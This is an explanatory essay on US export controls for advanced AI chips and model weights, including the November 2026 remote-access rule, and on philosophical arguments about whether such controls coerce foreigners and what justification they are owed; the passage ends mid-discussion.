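# Justifying Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Model Weights

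## What is restricted, by whom and how

An export control is a law that forbids supplying listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons, or requires a license to do so. States have long used such laws for weapons and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States began to apply them to advanced AI chips, the processors on which developers train and run leading AI models. In January 2025 it added the weights of some models, which are the learned numbers a model needs to run, and in November 2026 it removed them. Other governments restrict related goods. The Netherlands and Japan, for instance, require licenses to export chipmaking machines. The American controls reach furthest, because American companies design most of the leading chips and factories almost everywhere use American tools to make them. Most of the debate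 about whether export controls are justified concerns the American ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations. These often amended rules set out which items need a licence, for which countries and for which buyers. Most of the chip controls are licence requirements, not outright bans, but the difference can be small in practice. For some buyers the Bureau applies a "presumption of denial", meaning that it will refuse a licence unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to.

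### Chips and weights as kinds of good

To train a model, a developer repeatedly runs enormous amounts of text or other data through it, measures its errors, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. Answering one user's question takes far less computing, but a popular service answers many questions, and an AI agent may work on a single task for hours. Both training and answering consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and AI chips do a huge number of those multiplications at once. A developer who cannot get enough of these chips has to train smaller models, wait longer, find more efficient methods, or use worse chips.

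US rules measure a chip mainly by its "total processing performance", or TPP. This is roughly how many trillion operations the chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000. Many chips can do about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so multiplying by length keeps the score about the same whichever length the manufacturer advertises.

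A chip is what economists call a rival good, because two buyers can't both have the same one. Each chip also has to be made in one of a small number of factories. Controls on chips can therefore be partly effective even if some chips get past them. If smugglers get a thousand chips through, the buyers have only those thousand and need to smuggle again to get more.

Weights differ from chips because they are a file, which can be copied almost for free while the original holder keeps theirs. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, where customers can use the model without receiving the file. A single theft or leak is enough to end this control, because whoever has the file can make unlimited copies. Once a developer lets anyone download the weights, as with an open-weight model, a licence can no longer restrict access to them. But running the largest models takes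 many advanced chips, so a chip shortage limits what someone can do even with stolen weights.

Remote access falls somewhere between exporting chips and exporting model weights. A company in Shanghai can rent time on chips in Kuala Lumpur. The chips are still rival goods, since an hour used by one customer is unavailable to others, but nothing physical crosses a border when the customer changes. The November 2026 rule is largely an attempt to deal with this.

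### How a licence decision works

Suppose an American company wants to sell several thousand advanced chips to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. Under the Bureau's licensing guidance, the company would go through roughly these steps.

1. *Jurisdiction.* The exporter asks whether the regulations cover the item at all. They cover goods located in the United States, goods of US origin wherever they are, and a good many foreign-made goods too.
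2. *The control list.* The exporter looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. Most ordinary goods have no entry of their own, and exporters can usually ship them without a licence.
3. *Destination.* The code and the country together settle whether the exporter needs a licence. The regulations sort countries into groups. The most important group here is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It has more than 20 members, among them China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan, as Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, lists them. Malaysia is not in D:5, but since 19 November 2026 advanced chips have needed a licence to go there as well.
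4. *End user.* The exporter checks who will receive the chips, whether that buyer is on a list of restricted persons, and where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters.
5. *End use.* An unobjectionable buyer may have a purpose that triggers a licence requirement, such as weapons development, certain supercomputers or, now, renting out computing power to Chinese companies.
6. *Exception or application.* If any earlier step has produced a licence requirement, the exporter looks for a standing exception. If none fits, it applies to the Bureau, which consults other departments and then grants the licence, grants it with conditions, or refuses.

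Several of these steps depend on what the exporter knows. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking obvious questions about its customer.

A company that ships without a required licence, or breaks the conditions of one, risks criminal and civil penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act, as Congress passed it in 2018, a wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The Bureau can also impose civil fines and bar a firm from US exports.

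### Goods made abroad, listed buyers and foreign staff

A Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the leading AI chips, so the United States would have little control over them if it regulated only exports from its own territory. Its foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to a good made abroad if the good is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Conditions about the destination or buyer narrow the rule's scope. Because advanced chip factories depend on American design software and machinery, a Taiwanese manufacturer may need US permission to sell to a customer in a third country, even if no American takes part in the sale. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security created new versions of the rule for chipmaking equipment, with the stated purpose of impairing the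 ability of certain countries and companies to produce advanced chips themselves.

The Entity List names foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals. Anyone sending them the items specified in their entry needs a licence, which the Bureau often refuses. The list lets the government cut off one buyer in a country whose other companies can trade freely. It can also apply to goods too ordinary to appear on the control list.

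A deemed export occurs when someone in the United States shares controlled technology or source code with a foreign national. If an employer in California shows controlled chip designs to a foreign engineer, US law treats that as an export to the country of her most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and the employer may need a licence first. The rule does not apply to foreigners who have US permanent residence or to refugees to whom the United States has granted protection. It covers only technology and source code, so an engineer who merely uses a finished chip at work does not normally trigger it.

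### US policy from 2022 to 2026

The first controls came on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised them a year later, describes them as covering advanced computing chips, chipmaking machines and supercomputers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that the revision changed the technical parameters that determine which chips are covered and added a duty to notify the government about some chips just below the thresholds. From 17 November 2023, the revision also required a licence for shipments to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, wherever they took delivery. Before that, a Chinese group could try to buy through a subsidiary in a country with looser rules.

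On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended chip licensing to the whole world, sorted countries into three tiers, and put a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. Just before that date, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters could not be certain which older requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau issued guidance on one of them, the headquarters requirement of November 2023. The guidance confirmed that this requirement had never lapsed, according to Greenberg Traurig's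 *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

In between, the government had loosened the rules for China itself. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The chips had to score below 21,000 TPP and have a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, limits that Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples of each batch, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what goes to customers for use in the United States. The buyer also has to have procedures against unauthorised remote use. H200 sales were also subject to a 25% charge.

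The relaxation did not cover Chinese companies' sites outside D:5 countries and Macau, for which the Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore. This suggests that the controls had several aims, not just keeping chips out of China. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* makes the related observation that, from 2025 to mid-2026, the government increasingly used export controls as a tool of foreign policy, whereas earlier it had used them mainly for national security.

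### The rule of November 2026

The current rule is an "interim final rule", which means that it took effect before the public could comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security released it on 16 November 2026, and it came into force on publication three days later. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau unusually credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with both writing and directing the rule. Under an executive order, US government documents now use the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence. The rule's stated purpose is to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment.

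The Bureau advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley (2026). This left a gap in the controls, because a data centre outside China could lawfully rent out chips to a Chinese customer even though shipping them to that customer would have required a licence.

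The new rule still attaches the licence requirement to the chips, so it does not simply reverse that advice, but it uses the data centre's customers to determine when the requirement applies. The rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a supplier to have a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give certain customers direct or indirect access to a "significant volume" of computing power. Those customers are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. The Bureau reviews applications case by case.

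"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, which is about 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling of 21,000, or 750 of the 16,000-point chips in the earlier example. This is a modest installation, since leading developers train their models on clusters many times larger. The threshold therefore allows small rentals but applies well below the scale of a frontier training run. An operator cannot stay under it by spreading a customer's work over several sites if those sites share resources as one system, because the Bureau counts such "linked data centers" together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

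Under the headquarters test, whether a customer counts as Chinese depends on where the company or its parent is headquartered, regardless of the nationality of the people in it. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group meets the test even if all its staff are Singaporean, while a start-up that Chinese citizens founded and run from London does not. However, the Bureau expects suppliers to investigate whether persons in the listed countries own or control a customer.

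Obligations can also arise long after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator must get a licence at that point, whether or not it took part in the original purchase. The usual *de minimis* allowance, which exempts foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled American content, does not apply; Morrison Foerster describes the new control as in effect "see-through". Data centres that had such customers before publication have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". The firm calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable, so this part of the rule could be litigated or revised.

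The new control exempts one large commercial use from licensing, namely systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies. The Bureau considers that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as training and running advanced models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, espionage or disinformation.

The rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Diversion is the passing of controlled goods from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier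 reports the transactions, monthly according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American-owned data centre in Johor can therefore face different rules from a Malaysian-owned one for the same chip. The government also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may consider consequences that include restricting their exports to the United States.

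The rule makes it harder for chip factories to show that an advanced chip is not a controlled AI chip when its designer is in one of the places that now need a licence. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control list entry for model weights, 4E091, which the government had never enforced. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies to all destinations, even though the Diffusion Rule introduced that extension.

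The rule was still in force on 5 December 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security had it on its home page with answers to common questions and instructions for the exempt companies' reports. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the Bureau may amend the rule afterwards. Writing on 4 December in *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) expect further legislation from Congress and name two bills, RASA and MATCH.

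### Two senses of membership

Discussions of who may be shut out of a technology often depend on who is a "member", a word with two meanings. A person can be a member of a political community. American citizens, for example, belong to the community whose legislature passed the Export Control Reform Act, but a Malaysian citizen living in Johor does not. Foreign residents are a disputed case because they live under a country's laws, and usually pay its taxes, without a vote in its national elections. A state can also be a member of an agreement, as most states are of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Calling such a state a "party" and using "member" only for people avoids confusion.

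Being party to a treaty is distinct from being a member of a political community. Brazil is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and India is not, but Brazilians and Indians are equally non-members of the American political community. A state becomes a party by agreeing to take on the treaty's duties, and it can usually withdraw, while most people are born into a political community and can join another only if that community lets them.

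The chip rules do not closely follow either citizenship or membership in an agreement. They depend partly on where a company is headquartered, which is a poor guide to the citizenship of its employees, shareholders or users. The Bureau added five countries to the list in November 2026 based on its own assessment of the risk that chips would be diverted through them, not because they had stayed out of an agreement.

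## Who is coerced by an export control

When the Bureau of Industry and Security refuses a licence to export chips, an American manager who ships them anyway can go to prison. The foreign buyer faces no penalty for wanting the chips, but doesn't get them. Both might complain that the US government has coerced them. It matters whose complaint is correct because many political philosophers think that coercing people requires a special justification, which a government doesn't owe to everyone it disappoints.

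### Threats, force and refusals

Most accounts of coercion begin with a robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) traces the most influential of them to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. Roughly, on that account, one person coerces another by using threats to put pressure on her will. A threat, unlike an offer, would leave her worse off if she didn't comply, so the account needs a baseline to compare her situation with. Anderson's rival account instead emphasises the coercer's power to enforce demands, which states and armed robbers have and most people lack. Law fits both accounts, because states enforce it either by direct force or by punishing those who break it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes.

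A definition broad enough for both is that coercion subjects a person's options to someone else's will by threat or force. A government that wants to keep chips from a foreign buyer may do any of these things:

- *Threaten someone with a penalty.* The fines and prison terms for shipping without a licence are threats of this kind.
- *Physically stop someone.* Customs officers seize a crate at the port, or police arrest the smuggler.
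- *Decline to supply someone.* A government laboratory that owns spare chips ignores a foreign order for them.

Threats of prison and physical force are both coercive under this definition, while declining to supply someone is not, at least on its face. A licence refusal resembles a laboratory declining to supply someone, with the important difference that the government doesn't own the chips it is withholding.

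Some philosophers would not demand extra justification for a law just because it is coercive. The blog essay *Coercion, Prevention and the Nature of Autonomy* (2010) explains that, for Kant, law secures each person's freedom alongside everyone else's, partly through coercion. But a Kantian still has to ask whether a particular law lets everyone's freedom coexist, and knowing whom it constrains and how helps to answer that.

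### The dispute between Abizadeh and Miller

The most useful debate on this question is about immigration. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), the political theorist Arash Abizadeh argued that a democracy has no right to control its borders unilaterally.

1. People should be able to lead autonomous lives. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, he says this takes the mental capacity to form and pursue plans, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence, which is freedom from subjection to another's will through coercion or manipulation.
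2. Coercion always invades independence, even if it leaves the person plenty of options. A state must therefore either justify its coercion or stop it.
3. In a democracy, the state owes that justification to everyone it subjects to coercion, and they must have a real chance to take part in making the rules. It isn't enough that they could reasonably have accepted them.
4. Border controls subject foreigners to coercion as well as citizens.
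5. A state therefore needs to decide its border rules jointly with foreigners, or get the authority to decide alone from a process in which foreigners had a say.

In Abizadeh's account, a state subjects you to a coercive threat if it tells you it will do something to you should you act in a certain way, intends this as a reason for you not to act, and you believe both that it can and will do it and that you would be worse off. Such a threat is enough to subject you to coercion if it involves physical force against you. You needn't want to do the forbidden thing. A law against murder subjects peaceful people to coercion too, and a Zambian who has never thought of moving to the United States is subject to its border laws. Abizadeh doesn't rely on the broader principle that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it.

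David Miller rejected the fourth step in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010). He distinguished coercion, which forces someone to do a fairly specific thing, from prevention, which rules out one thing and leaves other options open. *The Debate of Immigration* (Nguyen 2014) sets out his examples. A mugger who demands your cash coerces you, while a householder who keeps out an unwelcome neighbour only prevents him from entering, although the police may use coercion if he persists. If Peter wants to take Jane to a Thai restaurant and she says she'll come to any restaurant but a Thai one, she rules out an option without making him any less independent. Miller also argued that "hypothetical coercion", which people would face only if they did something they may never have considered, does not damage their autonomy. In his view, prevention needs some justification because it restricts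 freedom, but it does not give the person prevented a right to take part in the decision. According to *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration* (Mendoza 2020), he accepted in a later book that prevention and coercion differ only in degree.

*Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (Abizadeh 2010) replied that Miller had confused a threat with the force used to carry it out. Someone who obeys the law avoids prison but not the threat of prison, which may be why they obeyed. Miller had made the same point himself against Friedrich Hayek in 1989. Abizadeh altered the restaurant example so that Jane threatens to kill Peter or lock him up if he eats Thai food. Peter can still go to every other restaurant, yet Jane is clearly coercing him. Abizadeh concluded that "preventative laws are coercive laws." Much of the law forbids actions rather than commanding them, so Miller's view, he argued,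 would exempt even the law against murder from democratic justification.

Abizadeh has the stronger argument about threats of force. If Jane threatens to kill Peter, she coerces him no matter how many other restaurants he can go to. But Miller's verdict on the original example, in which Jane only declines to give Peter her company, still holds, and Abizadeh accepts it. The two philosophers therefore agree that an ordinary refusal that leaves a person with good alternatives does not coerce him.

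Miller's second defence is to reject the third step. In *Controlling Immigration in the Name of Self-Determination*, Miller gives the example of a women's sports club whose guards sometimes have to throw out male intruders. The guards coerce these men, but nobody thinks the men should therefore get a vote on club policy. This argument concerns what a state owes the people it coerces and doesn't settle who those people are.

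### One shipment and five people

Suppose an American company designs an advanced AI chip and has it made in Taiwan. The company wants to send 2,000 of the chips to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and the Bureau grants a licence on condition that they stay there. A university in Wuhan, China, asks to buy another 800. The company would gladly sell them, but the Bureau refuses a licence. A firm in Nairobi, Kenya, rents computing time from the Johor data centre, which has raised its prices because it now has to pay lawyers to check its customers.

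The *American seller* is under a threat that meets Abizadeh's conditions for coercion, since its managers risk prison if they ship to Wuhan despite the control. By Miller's test, however, the government is only preventing the sale, because the company can sell to many other customers and its managers can do many other things. Taken strictly, his test therefore implies that the control does not coerce even the Americans it binds most directly, which is hard to accept of a law that can send someone to prison.

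The *Taiwanese manufacturer* is under a threat too. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can face American penalties for selling the same chips to Wuhan without US permission, even though the sale is between Taiwan and China. The threat is credible because the Bureau can issue subpoenas, investigate abroad and make arrests, as Steinfeld notes in *Chips, China and Choke Points*. A manager who never leaves Taiwan may reasonably think prison unlikely, but one who has to visit customers in California will take the threat more seriously.

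Abizadeh anticipated this kind of law in a footnote. He wrote that most laws don't address outsiders, so a Nigerian law about conduct in Nigeria doesn't threaten someone in Ohio. But he named an exception, the Helms–Burton Act of 1996, in which the United States threatened foreign companies that traded with Cuba. Such a law, he argued, requires justification to outsiders just as border laws do. He considered these laws rare, but they are no longer rare in chipmaking. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, from the think tank CSIS, explains that the December 2024 rule on chipmaking machines covers foreign-made machines containing any chip of US origin, and defines that origin so broadly that practically every chip has it.

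The *Malaysian data-centre owner* received the chips lawfully but is still under an American threat. The owner would need American permission to resell 800 of them to Wuhan, or to rent a large volume of computing to a Chinese company, even if Malaysian law allowed it. Miller would again say that the owner has other customers. James's argument in *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* offers a better defence of the control. He agrees with Abizadeh that preventive laws coerce, but disputes how many people are subject to them. James cycles past a prison near his home, and he argues that the guards' power does not extend to him unless a court sends him there or he sets out to visit. He also thinks that a state needs democratic approval only from people who are subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. On this view, the United States does not need the Malaysian owner's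 approval, because the owner chose to buy American chips and could have bought others.

This argument works for a buyer who knew the conditions when he bought. It works less well for the rule of November 2026, which also applies to data centres that had installed their chips and signed up Chinese customers before the rule existed. Their owners could not have chosen a condition that nobody had yet written. They may have known that American rules change often, but that doesn't mean they agreed to whatever rule came next.

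The Chinese university has been refused, but the US government isn't threatening to punish its staff for asking, and no American officer is holding them back. They could face American charges only if they did something further, such as conspiring with a smuggler. *Coercion, Prevention and the Nature of Autonomy* illustrates Miller's idea of prevention with someone who refuses to marry you, which leaves you free to marry someone else. The university's case is different because the American company wants to make the sale. A closer comparison is a father who threatens his daughter with violence if she marries the man she has accepted. He coerces his daughter, and the suitor loses a willing partner because of a threat made to her.

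Abizadeh's definition of a threat doesn't cover the suitor or the university, because the threatened penalty would not fall on them. He leaves open whether a state can coerce people by removing an option in advance without using force against them. Even if it can't, the university has a complaint that an applicant to the government laboratory lacks, because the university has lost a trade that both sides wanted. If the government has no good reason to threaten the seller, it has no good reason to stop that trade.

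The *Kenyan firm* is affected but not coerced. It pays more for the same service, but nobody has forbidden it anything or refused to deal with it. According to the university handout *Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt said that a merchant who raises his prices is making customers a poorer offer, not threatening them. The control could also lower what the firm pays, since chips that China can't buy may become cheaper for everyone else, and no one would say that the United States was then coercing the firm.

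American law forbids anyone who might hold these chips from passing them on without permission. In Abizadeh's broad sense of "subject to", then, the Nairobi firm is perhaps subject to the same threat as the Johor owner, even though it has no chips to pass on. But James's objection seems right here, because the firm has nothing to avoid until it acquires controlled chips or helps someone else move them.

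These cases show that who is coerced by an export control depends more on its reach than on its strictness. If the United States controlled only shipments from its own territory, it would mainly threaten American companies and others doing business there, even if it banned every shipment. Foreigners abroad would face refusals or higher prices. Once its rules follow the goods abroad, it threatens people in Hsinchu and Johor over what they do at home, even if it grants most of the licences they request.

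### When the supplier has no substitute

Whether the controls make a Chinese university worse off depends on the baseline. Nozick compared a person's situation with the normal course of events, and before October 2022 a Chinese university could normally buy American chips of this kind. Frankfurt's alternative, the "subtraction baseline", is roughly how things would stand without the party making the proposal. Without the US government, the seller would ship the chips and the university would be better off, but without the American chip industry as well, there would be no such chips to buy. A defender of the controls may reply that the university has lost only a benefit, since nobody owed it American chips and it is no worse off than if Americans had never invented them. This reply depends on counting the government and the industry as a single supplier, although the industry wanted to sell.

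Even if we grant that assumption, the reply fails in some cases. If a company owns the only well in a desert and turns away a thirsty traveller, it has threatened no one, but it would be absurd to say that he has lost only a benefit. Raz's second condition of autonomy, an adequate range of options, can therefore fail without any threat. According to Abizadeh, Miller concedes something similar, that prevention needs democratic justification when it leaves people without adequate options.

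Some suppliers in the chip industry have no substitute. CSIS notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. But people can be denied an irreplaceable machine and still have adequate options. A Chinese factory without one can still make older chips, and its engineers can still have good careers. The university in Wuhan can use Chinese processors or train smaller models. It has lost something valuable, perhaps several years of research, but it is not in the traveller's position. A hospital would be closer to that position if its patients could get some life-saving treatment only through a system that ran on the forbidden chips. How much a refusal takes away therefore depends on what people need the chips for, which may change as more services come to rely on AI.

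A supplier's refusal to deal can also work as a threat when the buyer has no substitute. Jane's refusal to eat Thai food is harmless because Peter can have dinner without her. But a Taiwanese chip factory can't easily run without American tools, so if Washington threatens to cut it off unless it stops selling to a customer, the factory may obey even if no one threatens prison. Similarly, the American warning of trade restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion puts pressure on Malaysia's government as well as on its companies.

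Writers on international relations often reserve the term "economic coercion" for cases where a government disrupts trade, or threatens to, unless the target gives in to a stated demand. Székely (2024), in *Export Restrictions in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Computing*, quotes a definition of this kind by the political scientist Daniel Drezner and thinks American chip controls on China clearly fit it. A flat refusal does not seem to fit, however, since the university in Wuhan could not get its chips by giving in to any demand. The definition fits much better when the United States tells a Taiwanese company or the Malaysian government what it must do to keep its access. Székely finds it unsettled whether international law forbids such pressure. A 1970 UN declaration condemns the use of economic measures to make another state subordinate its sovereign rights, but it is not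 binding, and lawyers disagree about whether the UN Charter's ban on "force" covers economic pressure.

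## Whether non-members are owed a different justification

The United States threatens the data-centre owner in Johor with penalties and only refuses the university in Wuhan, but both can ask it to justify its rule. It might owe them only a *sufficientarian* justification, which shows that the rule leaves people with their basic rights and enough to live decently. Or it might owe them an *egalitarian* one, which compares people's shares and shows that the rule gives everyone's interests equal weight, so that even those who end up with least have reason to accept it. On a common view, a state owes an egalitarian justification to its own members and only a sufficientarian one to everybody else.

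Suppose that American laboratories have a hundred times as many advanced chips per researcher as Kenyan ones, partly because of export controls. The egalitarian standard requires the US government to justify that gap, while the sufficientarian standard requires a justification only if Kenyans have less than enough.

### Why a state might owe outsiders less

The modern debate starts with John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls argued for a "difference principle", under which inequalities in wealth and similar goods are just only if they benefit the worst-off, but he applied it only within a single state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), this limit immediately troubled many philosophers, because the country people are born in is as much a matter of luck as their race or class. Anyone who wanted to keep the limit needed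 a reason to treat citizenship differently from race or class.

Michael Blake argued in 2001 that a state owes its citizens a justification it doesn't owe foreigners, as the legal theorist Oisin Suttle summarises (Suttle (2014), in *Equality in Global Commerce*). In Blake's view, coercion violates people's autonomy, so a state has to justify it by reasons that everyone subject to it could accept. A legal system coerces citizens all the time, and it also settles what each of them gets, because it defines what they may own and how they may transfer it. The worst-off could be expected to accept such a system only if no alternative would leave the worst-off better placed, which is the difference principle. Blake accepts that states sometimes coerce foreigners, but he thinks this coercion doesn't call for the same justification because it isn't continuous or aimed at individuals in the way that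 domestic law is. He still thinks foreigners have some claims, and in a 2013 book he argued for a general duty to secure a minimum of autonomy for every human being (Sangiovanni (2016), in *Is Coercion a Ground of Distributive Justice?*).

Thomas Nagel's 2005 version relies on the claim that members of a state both live under its rules and are the people in whose name it makes them. Because the state expects members to accept the rules as their own, they share responsibility for any resulting inequalities and can ask why they should put up with them. The state expects no such acceptance from outsiders. Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018) quotes Nagel's conclusion that a state need only tell outsiders that its policies "do not violate their prepolitical human rights", meaning the rights people have regardless of which state they belong to.

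On Nagel's account, the Bureau of Industry and Security could simply tell the university in Wuhan that nobody has a human right to an advanced chip. It would owe a fuller answer to an engineer in Ohio whose employer lays her off after losing its Chinese customers, because the law that led to the layoff was made partly in her name.

The Johor owner doesn't fit this account well. The November 2026 rule makes the owner check customers and sometimes apply for a licence, so the United States expects continuing compliance from someone in whose name it doesn't claim to act. Nagel seems committed to saying that the United States owes the owner *less* because the owner plays only one of the two roles. Pomona College's notes on a class discussion raise the similar worry that a dictator who never claimed to act for his subjects would apparently owe them less equality than a democracy owes its citizens.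 Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, objects that Nagel's argument rests on "a perverse normative principle". Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, argues that Nagel's own premises make justice apply to the system of states as a whole.

Sangiovanni raises a different problem for Blake's version. He imagines a just state in which a terrorist attack disables the police and army for several years. Most citizens go on obeying the law and paying their taxes out of solidarity. Then some rich citizens announce that they no longer owe steeply progressive taxes, because nobody can force them to pay. They seem plainly wrong. But if equality still matters among citizens when the state has stopped coercing them, the lack of coercion abroad can't show that equality doesn't matter there. Blake replied that these citizens still face an implicit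 threat of losing the law's protection. Sangiovanni answers that our judgement stays the same even if we suppose that people who don't pay keep all their rights.

Under Blake's later definition of coercion, a proposal coerces people only if it would leave them worse off than they morally ought to be. As Sangiovanni points out, a threat to stop trading is then coercive only if the trade was already owed. So to decide whether the United States coerces Wuhan by refusing it chips, we would first have to know whether it owed Wuhan the chips, which we can't learn from the definition. The definition also undermines Blake's main example of state coercion, criminal law, because a state that fairly punishes murderers would no longer count as coercing them.

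### Equal standing across borders

Cosmopolitans deny that national borders weaken people's claims to justice. Thomas Pogge called nationality "one further deep contingency", like race or social class. Charles Beitz argued that trade has already made the world one scheme of cooperation, so Rawls's own reasoning applies to everyone in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Barry objected that people have traded pottery and weapons since prehistoric times, and we would hardly say they formed a single cooperative enterprise with their trading partners.

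Barry's picture of separate peoples swapping finished goods doesn't fit advanced chips well. No country currently makes the best ones alone, and orders from many countries help pay for the next design. But if people's claim to a fair share comes from cooperation, a long-standing Chinese customer has a stronger claim than a rural clinic that has never bought a chip. Caney, in *Coercion, Justification and Inequality*, takes the more cosmopolitan position that egalitarian principles apply globally, and rejects Blake's view that they require a coercive state.

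Abizadeh points out that justice may need shared institutions only as a means of achieving it, in which case their absence is a reason to build them. The inhabitants of a town without a court can still wrong one another, and they have good reason to set one up. This weakens the usual argument that justice stops at the border, which Rawls's followers often base on the claims that justice applies only to people who share basic institutions and that no such institutions exist worldwide.

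A cosmopolitan could support an export control if it prevented a disaster that would have hit poor countries hardest. Cosmopolitans would judge the control by how it affects people, especially the worst-off, compared with the available alternatives.

### Giving affected people a say

The all-affected principle holds that people should be able to influence decisions that affect their interests. It concerns who should take part in a decision, rather than what reasons could justify it. In their introduction to a volume on the principle, Fung and Gray describe people who have no democratic way to influence a democracy that profoundly affects their interests, because it is organised by territory. The firm in Nairobi that pays more for computing is in roughly this position.

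The principle is hard to make precise. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether it covers every interest or only especially significant ones, and whether a decision must actually affect them, or only probably or possibly. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle can't be limited to people actually affected, because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who takes part in deciding. For example, the Bureau could not have waited to see whether its rule affected data-centre owners in Johor before deciding whether to consult them on it. Goodin concluded that the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is nearly everyone on Earth.

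The critique *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of determining the boundaries of democratic units. It also points out that the principle excludes people as well as including them. On a narrower reading, an American with no stake in chips would lose her say over American chip policy. And if people have a say because of their interests, it isn't obvious why someone with a small interest should have as much say as someone with a large one.

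A worldwide vote on chip thresholds will not happen, but a more modest version of the principle would require officials to hear affected foreigners and consider their losses. The comment period on the November 2026 rule partly allows this, because foreign companies can submit comments. However, officials can ignore objections, so foreigners who comment also need to know which ones the government must answer.

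### Trade measures and domestic measures

For Suttle, the answer depends on the kind of rule as well as on who is asking. He keeps Blake's idea that a state must justify coercion to those subject to it, but he defines coercion more broadly than threats and force. He counts people as coerced when an institution they didn't choose shapes their basic rights and duties, or determines their share of the gains from cooperation. In this sense the United States coerces the Wuhan university as well as the Johor owner. He also thinks we have to assess each state's rules separately, since no world government combines the rules of some 200 states into one system.

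A measure coerces people *directly* if it involves them as part of the way it is meant to work, and *indirectly* if it affects them only as a side effect. Suttle bases this distinction on the doctrine of double effect, a disputed principle that harming someone as a means is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. He follows Warren Quinn, who argued that using people for purposes they have no say in shows them less respect than disregarding their interests does. A state can defend many side effects by appealing to self-determination, a people's claim to run its own affairs, which every people has reason to value. But that claim doesn't extend to governing others, so to coerce foreigners directly, a state needs an end that they have reason to share. For example, a Malaysian may have reason to respect Americans' right to make their country richer without having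 any reason to help them do it.

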